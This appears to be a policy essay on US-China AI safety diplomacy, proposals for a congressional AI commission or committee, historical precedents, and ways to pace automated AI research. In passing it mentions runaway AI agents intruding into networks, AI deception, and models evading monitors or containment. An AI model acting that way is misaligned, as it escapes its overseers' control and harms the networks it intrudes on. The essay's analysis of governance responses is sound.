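In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva. TodayHeadline's *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety*, a repost of a Financial Times report, said that the White House and the British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings. The Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend.

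In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum took a delegation to Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) describes a May exchange in Singapore on research priorities, whose participants included researchers from Fudan University, Huawei and Japan's AI safety institute. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins, joined several discussions in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer and told NPR that she heard "a sense of shared vulnerability".

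Some of the ideas from these circles are modest enough for officials to try without a binding promise. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin by sharing limited information about incidents, including public reports, China Daily reported. Matt Sheehan suggested that specialists compare ways of building test environments that actually contain a model.

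### Law, secrecy and the state

If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese citizen, American export law treats the conversation as an export to China. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Published research is exempt, so scientists can discuss papers and most general ideas freely. They risk breaking the law when they discuss useful unpublished information, such as how a laboratory's containment failed.

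Some participants also work for organisations on the US Entity List, which restricts transfers of American technology. The US government added the developer Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2025, a year after people from both had signed IDAIS statements. Americans may still meet these participants, but need to know what the rules cover. The Liccardo-Kiley bill would remove some of these legal barriers for safety specialists. The Trump administration also restricted work with an ally, blocking American laboratories until 11 October from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

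Company secrecy probably limits the talks more than the law does. The people who know most about unreleased models have signed confidentiality agreements, and the academics who can speak freely often know only what the companies have published. Participants in an IDAIS meeting can discuss deception in AI systems in general, but those from laboratories could hardly describe an unreported failure in front of competitors.

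Chinese participants tend to be close to the state. Fu Ying, who signed three IDAIS statements, is a former vice foreign minister, and Tsinghua is a state university. These ties help ideas reach officials, which is one of the main reasons to hold the talks. But foreign participants cannot easily tell whether a Chinese scientist is expressing a personal judgement or an officially approved position. The newsletter AI Safety in China cautions that Chinese experts' published views are not official policy, though they help shape domestic debate.

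### Agreement among people who already worry

Organisers invite people who take the dangers seriously, so the participants' joint statements are weak evidence of what governments would accept. Leading scientists do not all agree either. In October, about 400 researchers from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign. He regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures.

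Kimmel's poll compared people in the unofficial dialogues with people who had negotiated officially with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Both groups scored 12 possible topics for an official AI dialogue from 1 to 5, once for importance and once for the chance of real progress. The groups broadly agreed that the topics mattered, but the former negotiators gave only two a better than even chance of real progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The people in the unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

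Former negotiators may be too pessimistic because they remember talks that collapsed over balloons and Taiwan, while people who have chosen to spend their time on dialogue may be too hopeful. But the former negotiators have more relevant experience for judging what governments will do, because they have negotiated with Chinese officials.

### Whether the talks changed policy

The strongest claim that such talks had an effect concerns the 2024 understanding that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that the understanding was possible only because of years of quiet dialogue. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* also lists agreement on this principle among the results of its work with Tsinghua.

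The United States had already adopted the principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the dialogue did not have to change American policy. It may have helped persuade China or shown each side which wording the other could accept, but the evidence for this comes from people who ran or joined the talks, and neither government has published its internal reasons.

The case that these talks affected China's general position is weaker. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Xi called in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control" of AI, a danger IDAIS scientists had been raising with Chinese officials since 2024. But China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for AI to remain under human control in October 2023, about two weeks before the first IDAIS statement. Chinese scientists may have influenced that text through domestic channels,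 in which case the international meetings were not decisive. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems and take a different form in each.

The 2024 official talks in Geneva show that even good preparation by outsiders can achieve little when governments ignore it. The Brookings-Tsinghua group had been meeting for more than four years by then, but Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the official session "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

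Beran's account of the military talks is better evidence, because she was the official who used the unofficial channel. Even in that case, officials had already decided they wanted contact and used outsiders to find a way to resume it. The unofficial talks appear to have made an existing policy easier to carry out.

Evidence that the talks had an effect would now need to be more distinctive than a shared phrase about human control. Influence would be a reasonable explanation if the incident channel's text contained a definition or trigger that had first appeared in a dated unofficial paper. A Chinese law delaying the release of open-weight models above a certain level of hacking ability would be stronger evidence of the London scientists' influence, because it would burden Chinese developers. Progress on a topic that Kimmel's former negotiators thought hopeless would suggest that participants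 in the unofficial talks had understood the two governments better than the negotiators did.

Comparing scientists' proposals with a signed agreement requires a record of who proposed what, and when. Kimmel wants the US government to invite public comments before the AI talks, as it did for the US-China Board of Trade. Scientists could then submit their proposals openly, and anyone could later check them against what the two governments signed.

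## National commissions and the order of steps

Scientists from rival countries can agree on a technical point before either government has decided what it wants, and the US government has not decided. Nine federal bodies have some authority over the issue, the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and President Trump rejects most limits. One way to reach a decision is a national commission, a temporary body that a government or legislature sets up to study a problem and recommend policy. Several Americans called for one, or for a committee of Congress with a similar job, in the autumn of 2026. The official dialogue with Beijing had begun by then, so the US government also has to choose whether to settle its position before it negotiates, while it negotiates, or after it has signed an agreement.

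### What a commission adds to talks

A negotiator needs to know what the country is prepared to give up. The closest thing to an American position on advanced AI is an accord that Trump signed in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. An American official could describe it to Beijing but could not promise that the companies would comply with it. A commission could recommend which of its measures should become mandatory, and which requirements the United States should accept if China accepted them too.

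An agreement also needs support from both parties to survive a change of president. The Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A treaty needs 67 votes if every senator takes part, so at least 11 Republicans would have to support it even if every Democrat did. Trump could avoid the vote with an executive agreement, but that might not outlast his presidency. Commissioners from both parties cannot commit their colleagues to an agreement, but a joint recommendation makes it harder for either party to call the result the other's idea.

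The United States would need new federal law to keep most promises about AI, because private companies build the systems. Even an incident channel works poorly if companies don't have to report incidents to the federal government. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* described a House draft from June that would require large developers to report critical safety incidents. The draft would also give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, a legal basis and $100 million a year. But it told federal agencies to promote AI standards through coalitions of "like-minded governments" and expressly excluded China. If Congress passed that provision while Treasury Secretary Bessent was discussing testing methods with Beijing, American officials would have conflicting instructions. A commission that studied domestic law and diplomacy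 together could point out such conflicts before Congress voted.

### The proposals of 2026

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary who is now at the Center for American Progress, made the most detailed proposal. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), published on 23 October, she asked Congress to create a bipartisan commission and give it six months to make an initial report. Its members would include leaders of the congressional committees for technology, commerce and national security, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. They would answer four questions:

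- What should the federal government do about AI, which abilities does it urgently need, and what emergency action could it take in the meantime?
- What must the developers and users of AI systems do, and how should the government enforce those duties?
- How should information about risks pass between developers, federal agencies and allied governments?
- Which international alliances are most urgent?

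China comes under the last question. Baird wants agreements with Beijing because China is the other leading developer of AI and has its own reasons to fear losing control of it. She wants Congress to require independent reviewers inside companies and government safety reviews now, without waiting for the commission.

Baird hoped the work would be done by spring, when a new Congress could act on it. No commission existed by early December. If Congress created one in January and its members started work in February, the initial report would arrive in August 2027.

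In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress argues for a joint committee of senators and representatives. It considers the threat from automated AI research urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The resolution that creates a joint select committee sets its powers and deadline.

Several senators want something similar. On 9 September, Ruben Gallego asked for a bipartisan select committee, and Ben Ray Luján did the same on 24 September, according to Keith (2026) in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Luján's committee would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the existing committees without replacing them, but he did not specify its membership or detailed jurisdiction in his letter. John Hickenlooper later pressed both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to support the idea. One of them,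 Chris Van Hollen, proposed passing bipartisan bills first, then forming a joint committee, then strengthening oversight by existing committees, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*.

Whether Congress creates a commission or a committee affects who can block it. Congress normally creates a commission by passing a law, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto in a full House would take 290 votes, at least 20 or 30 more than the Democrats have. A joint committee needs only a resolution of both houses, which does not go to the president, and a select committee needs a resolution of one house. Opponents in the Senate can still filibuster a resolution there, and ending debate takes 60 votes, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. A committee is therefore easier to create without Trump's help. A commission can include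 people from the companies who know the technology, but this gives those companies a role in writing their own rules.

The leaders of existing committees have less reason to like either kind. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now leads the Commerce Committee, said a plan to take AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Ron Wyden, who will lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first. Some incoming House chairs lobbied against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. On 1 December the Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen, and Schumer had not said whether he supported a joint committee.

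Yet the current division of work among committees is one reason AI bills move slowly. The June draft that FedScoop described was 269 pages long, and as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena reported. The safety rules for the largest models went to another committee and were still waiting for a hearing.

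### What earlier bodies achieved

Earlier American commissions and task forces took between two months and two and a half years to report, and the fastest had the narrowest question.

| Body | Members | Time to final report | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal committee, 1946 | Five senior figures, advised by five consultants | About two months | The Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected |
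| Scowcroft Commission, 1983 | Former officials and outside experts | Three months | Congress released money for a disputed missile, and President Reagan changed his START proposal |
| 9/11 Commission, 2002–2004 | Five Republicans and five Democrats | 20 months | A law reorganising the intelligence agencies, five months later |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021 | 15 commissioners, several from technology companies | About 30 months | Spending goals and a position on nuclear weapons |
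| House AI task force, 2024 | 24 representatives | Ten months | 89 recommendations and a series of bills |

**The Acheson-Lilienthal committee** did what advocates of a commission want. In January 1946 the United States was about to discuss atomic energy at the United Nations and had no plan to present. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. It gave the technical work to a group of consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power company. The consultants concluded that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, because a country could legally own nearly everything a bomb required. They proposed that an international authority own the dangerous materials and plants. If a government then seized a plant, other countries would have a clear warning.

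President Truman gave the negotiation to Bernard Baruch, who had not helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal plan and who, over Acheson's objections, added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union would probably have refused either version, but the change shows how little control a commission has over its proposals once it has reported. While the diplomats negotiated, Congress made cooperation harder by passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, its wartime partner.

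The same act created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the closest precedent for a joint committee on AI. It lasted until 1977 and, unusually for a joint committee, could send its own bills to both houses. Its members became experts, but critics complained that they also became promoters of nuclear power. A permanent AI committee could similarly come to depend on the companies it was meant to supervise.

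Baird stresses the precedent of the 9/11 Commission. Congress created it in November 2002, over a year after the attacks, and had to extend its 18-month deadline by 60 days. Its members agreed unanimously on their report in July 2004, and President Bush signed the resulting law in December. Baird adds that outsiders gave the commission a head start. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened a task force that within six months drafted a plan for intelligence agencies to share more information. Agencies began to adopt the plan before the commission had finished. An outside group could do similar preparatory work for an AI commission while Congress argued over its membership.

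Baird also cites a commission from the mid-1990s that urged American intelligence agencies to turn towards threats such as international terrorism. Its advice was good, but the agencies still failed to piece together what they knew before the attacks of September 2001. Congress reorganised them only after the attacks had killed almost 3,000 people. An AI commission would report to a Congress that had seen intrusions by runaway agents but no disaster on that scale.

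**The National Security Commission on AI** influenced both spending and diplomacy. In 2024 a group of senators led by Schumer set a goal of $32 billion for AI by 2026, which matched the goal in the commission's 2021 report, according to WFDD. The report is mostly about staying ahead of China, but it also advised the US government to affirm publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The United States adopted that position in 2022. Biden and Xi made their joint statement on the issue in November 2024, three years and eight months after the commission's report.

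The commission described this as existing American policy, and participants in unofficial talks also claim some credit, so nobody can say how much difference the commission's advice made. The case is still the best example on AI of the full sequence, from a commission's advice to an American policy and then a statement with China. It took almost four years to produce one principle that required neither government to give up much.

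The House AI task force is closest to what several senators now want, but its record is less encouraging. MeriTalk reported that the task force's 24 members came from 20 committees and produced 66 findings. By June 2025, six months after the report, members had reintroduced bills but no committee had taken them up, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025). Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* drew a similar conclusion in September 2026 about Congress's AI working groups in general, which had produced basic proposals and road maps. A committee without power over bills depends on other committees' leaders to advance its proposals, and those leaders see it as a rival.

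A commission may also decide that the country should race to build advanced AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a permanent body that advises Congress, made its top recommendation a program to pursue artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, The Washington Times (2024) reported. A commission's membership and the question Congress gives it therefore matter to people who see it as a route to an agreement. A commission on "managing risks shared with China" and one on "keeping America's lead" could hear the same witnesses and reach opposite conclusions.

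### China's closest equivalents

China has no equivalent of an American commission. Its leaders settle policy inside the Communist Party and need no votes from an opposition. The Party's own commissions, on subjects such as science and cyberspace, are standing groups of senior officials who do not hold public hearings or publish dissenting opinions.

China's closest equivalent to an expert panel is a committee that the science ministry formed in 2019 under Xue Lan, a scholar at Tsinghua University. It published principles for responsible AI that year and a code of ethics in 2021, neither legally binding. In 2025 several Chinese institutions also formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Neither body has a mandate to decide what China should offer the United States. The government has also moved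 slowly on legislation. It listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025 and continued with narrower rules.

Chinese negotiators could change their position faster than American ones, and with less explanation. They could also learn from an American commission's hearings and report which concessions the United States was ready to make, while American officials would have no comparable Chinese document. Putting the commission's advice on bargaining positions in a classified annex would reduce that disadvantage, but the public could not judge that part of the advice.

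### The cost of a year

Time matters more for a commission on AI than it did for most earlier commissions. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's November figures, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year (2^(12/3.6)).

If, at the start of a commission, the best models could complete half of the tasks that take a person 20 hours, then on this trend the best models a year later would complete half of the tasks that take 200 hours, or five working weeks. The table applies the formula to several periods. Its last column uses the slower doubling time of seven months that IFP cited.

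| Period | Example | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Acheson-Lilienthal committee | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | Baird's initial report | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | A one-year commission | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 20 months | 9/11 Commission | 47 times | 7.2 times |

A tenfold rise in the time horizon does not mean that AI becomes ten times as capable or dangerous. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time is still unreliable for much work. Skill at helping with a biological weapon or evading a monitor could grow faster or more slowly than the time horizon. The trend could also speed up or slow down, and the table shows how much the answer depends on the doubling time.

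The commission does not cause the rise either. Companies will keep improving their models during its year of hearings, as they would without the hearings. Waiting loses whatever an earlier agreement would have achieved in that year. For a limit on training, the loss is probably small at present, because neither government is offering one. For the incident channel, it could be large, because both governments have already promised it and an American agent could break into a Chinese network at any time.

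A commission that took a year, however, would be advising on models that did not exist when it heard its first witnesses. Its advice on who must report to whom would probably still apply, but a numerical threshold or a list of things AI cannot yet do could be out of date on publication. The commission could limit this problem by recommending that the law set the duties and leave the numbers to an agency that can revise them every few months. Baird's initial report after six months would also help, provided Congress acted on it before the final one. If her commission began in February 2027 and took as long as the 9/11 Commission, it would finish in October 2028, a month before a presidential election.

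### Four orders compared

Governments could put domestic policy, science and diplomacy in several orders. Each depends on a different group doing its part on time.

| Order | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, then talks | A quick report that Congress and the president adopt | The report is late or ignored, or leaves negotiators no room to compromise |
| Scientists, then officials | Enough data, and agreement beforehand on what the findings will decide | New data overturn the findings, or governments dispute what they mean |
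| Officials first, with the rest following | Leaders who stay interested, and promises that need little new law | Congress or the companies do not carry out the promise, or another dispute stops the talks |
| All three at once | Someone who passes results between the groups | The groups work to conflicting instructions or wait for one another |

Holding a national commission before international talks suits binding limits, which would need Senate votes and laws regulating companies. But a position that took two parties months to negotiate is hard to change. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators must satisfy the other government and their own legislators with the same text. If Republicans had accepted audits only in return for a promise that chip controls would stay, an American delegation could not trade chip controls for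 Chinese audits. The fixed position could help in bargaining, since the delegation could truthfully say that Congress would accept nothing else. But it could also leave no text that both governments would sign.

Followed strictly, this order would now mean suspending the dialogue with China until a commission had reported, which Baird does not ask for.

Governments can have scientists meet first and officials negotiate afterward. This was fast in 1958, when political talks on a nuclear test ban opened ten weeks after the Geneva experts finished. But new data soon undermined the experts' conclusions, and the talks failed. Researchers who test power meters for detecting hidden AI training also have little data so far. Scientists can tell governments how small a hidden training run would have to be to escape notice, but they can't decide how much risk of cheating a government should accept.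 This order therefore also needs officials who have thought about that risk before the results arrive.

The United States and China have put talks between officials first, with the rest to follow. This approach produced two published lists of results within five months of the May summit, faster than any commission could have. It has worked so far because the promises were small. Larger ones could go unratified, as SALT II did. President Carter signed that US-Soviet treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers in June 1979, but after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to put off its vote.

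Scher and colleagues give the most detailed version of this order in an appendix to MIRI's draft agreement. They describe six stages, from the present to that agreement and beyond.

1. The two presidents issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries begin tracking chips and researching verification.
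2. Senior AI and cybersecurity officials set up secure lines. Each year the two governments confidentially tell each other what their most consequential AI systems can do and where their data centres are, without sharing weights or algorithms. They also give notice of large training runs, and other countries begin to disclose similar information voluntarily.
3. The United States and China negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to verify them.
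4. The agreement takes effect and the limits begin.
5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. Governments put the solutions into practice and allow superintelligence to be built.

Scher and colleagues call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", and the two governments have already departed from its order. They have promised an incident channel, which resembles part of stage two, before issuing the joint declaration of stage one. This hardly matters, because such a channel is useful without a declaration. Moving from stage two to stage three is a much larger step. The first two stages consist of promises and information, which officials can largely provide on their own authority. In stage three, the governments would restrict their companies, but the scenario has no step in which Congress or the Chinese leadership decides to do so.

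The stages have no dates either, and whether the limits still work will depend on how long the stages take. Suppose the first three took three years. If the computing power needed for a given result falls threefold a year, as MIRI assumes, a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. IFP thinks training efficiency may be improving by at least ten times a year. At that rate, the same legal run would match one that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, which is larger than most current training runs. The negotiators would have to set the limit at the end of stage three, using measurements from that time, instead of keeping the number in the present draft.

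All three steps could proceed at once, so that a failure in one would not stop the others. If the House chairs blocked a committee, Bessent could still work on the channel, and if a trade dispute stopped the dialogue, Congress could still pass a reporting law. Luján came close to this approach in September. On the 23rd he joined Van Hollen and other Democrats in urging Trump to negotiate with China on standards for frontier AI, and the next day he asked for a select committee.

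The Cold War has two examples of people who connected the groups. The Scowcroft Commission worked in early 1983, while American and Soviet delegations were already negotiating START I. Reagan had failed to persuade Congress to pay for a new missile, the MX, and the commission combined support for it with a new approach to arms control. Reagan announced changes to the American proposal two months later, but in December the Soviet Union refused to set a date for resuming the talks. In 1985 the Senate formed a bipartisan group that travelled to Geneva to follow the negotiations. When Reagan signed a treaty on medium-range missiles in 1987, senators from both parties already knew its contents, and the Senate approved it 93 to 5 in May 1988. Popular support for the treaty and a Republican president also helped.

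A few senators and representatives could observe the AI dialogue in the same way. This would cost little, require no commission and give the next Congress a reason to protect any agreement the delegations reached. Beijing might object to including critics of China, and Trump has no obvious wish to include his opponents.

Taking these steps at the same time also has risks. A Chinese official who heard Bessent propose shared testing while a House draft excluded China from standards work might reasonably wonder who spoke for Washington. A commission could also become an excuse for delay if the Treasury waits for its report and Congress waits for the Treasury.

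### Preparing tools before deciding

Some people who disagree about whether to slow AI down agree on building the means to do so. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement warning that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,000 people signed the statement at first, and the total later passed 1,300.

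The statement does not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Its signers disagreed about what should come next. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government stepped in. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

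Such a broad list of signers shows that preparation is easier to support than a limit, but it is much weaker evidence of what those people would accept if the tools existed. The request has had some effect in Congress. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, wrote a bill that would have a federal standards agency track how far AI is improving itself, and Whitesides's office described the bill as a direct response to the statement.

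IFP examined the statement's argument in its August report. It found good evidence that AI companies were automating more of their research, but was much less certain about how fast this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It therefore looked for measures that would be worth taking even if the danger turned out to be small. It also proposed a more exact definition of "pacing". A government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research posed severe risks and at what level. A company that passed that level would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely.

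Two of IFP's 23 recommendations concern other countries. In Recommendation 22, IFP proposes that the United States and China use their dialogue to write guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. They would also discuss which verification technologies they might use and whether each side or a third party should do the auditing. IFP sees a precedent in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which American and Chinese companies both signed in Seoul in 2024. In Recommendation 23, IFP asks countries with national AI institutes, including China, to work on common guidelines and verification methods. American and Chinese developers use large amounts of computing power in third countries, and IFP argues that a verification scheme covering only the United States and China would miss that computing power.

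Neither recommendation requires a treaty, a new law or a prior decision to slow down, so both would fit into any of the four orders more easily than a limit would. A commission could begin work while engineers tested meters, and its members could then see the test results instead of arguing about whether verification was possible.

But IFP also wants Washington to tighten controls on chips, chipmaking machines and cloud computing for China. It estimates that the American lead in AI models is about eight months and could grow to more than two years. IFP thinks the longer lead would provide bargaining power and time for safety work. Chinese officials already ask what cooperation means while Washington restricts their computing power, and they would be more likely to see the plan as a race with some research added. An American delegation that took recommendation 22 to Beijing would have to explain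 why the two policies belonged together.

Preparing now also leaves the hardest decision, when to use the tools, for later, possibly when horizons are ten times as long. The statement names no event that should cause governments to use them. IFP's thresholds would provide one if the United States and China agreed in advance on the thresholds, who would measure them, and how soon the two governments would meet after a company crossed one. Without such an agreement, each government could finish its own meters and guidelines and still need months to decide whether to use the tools.
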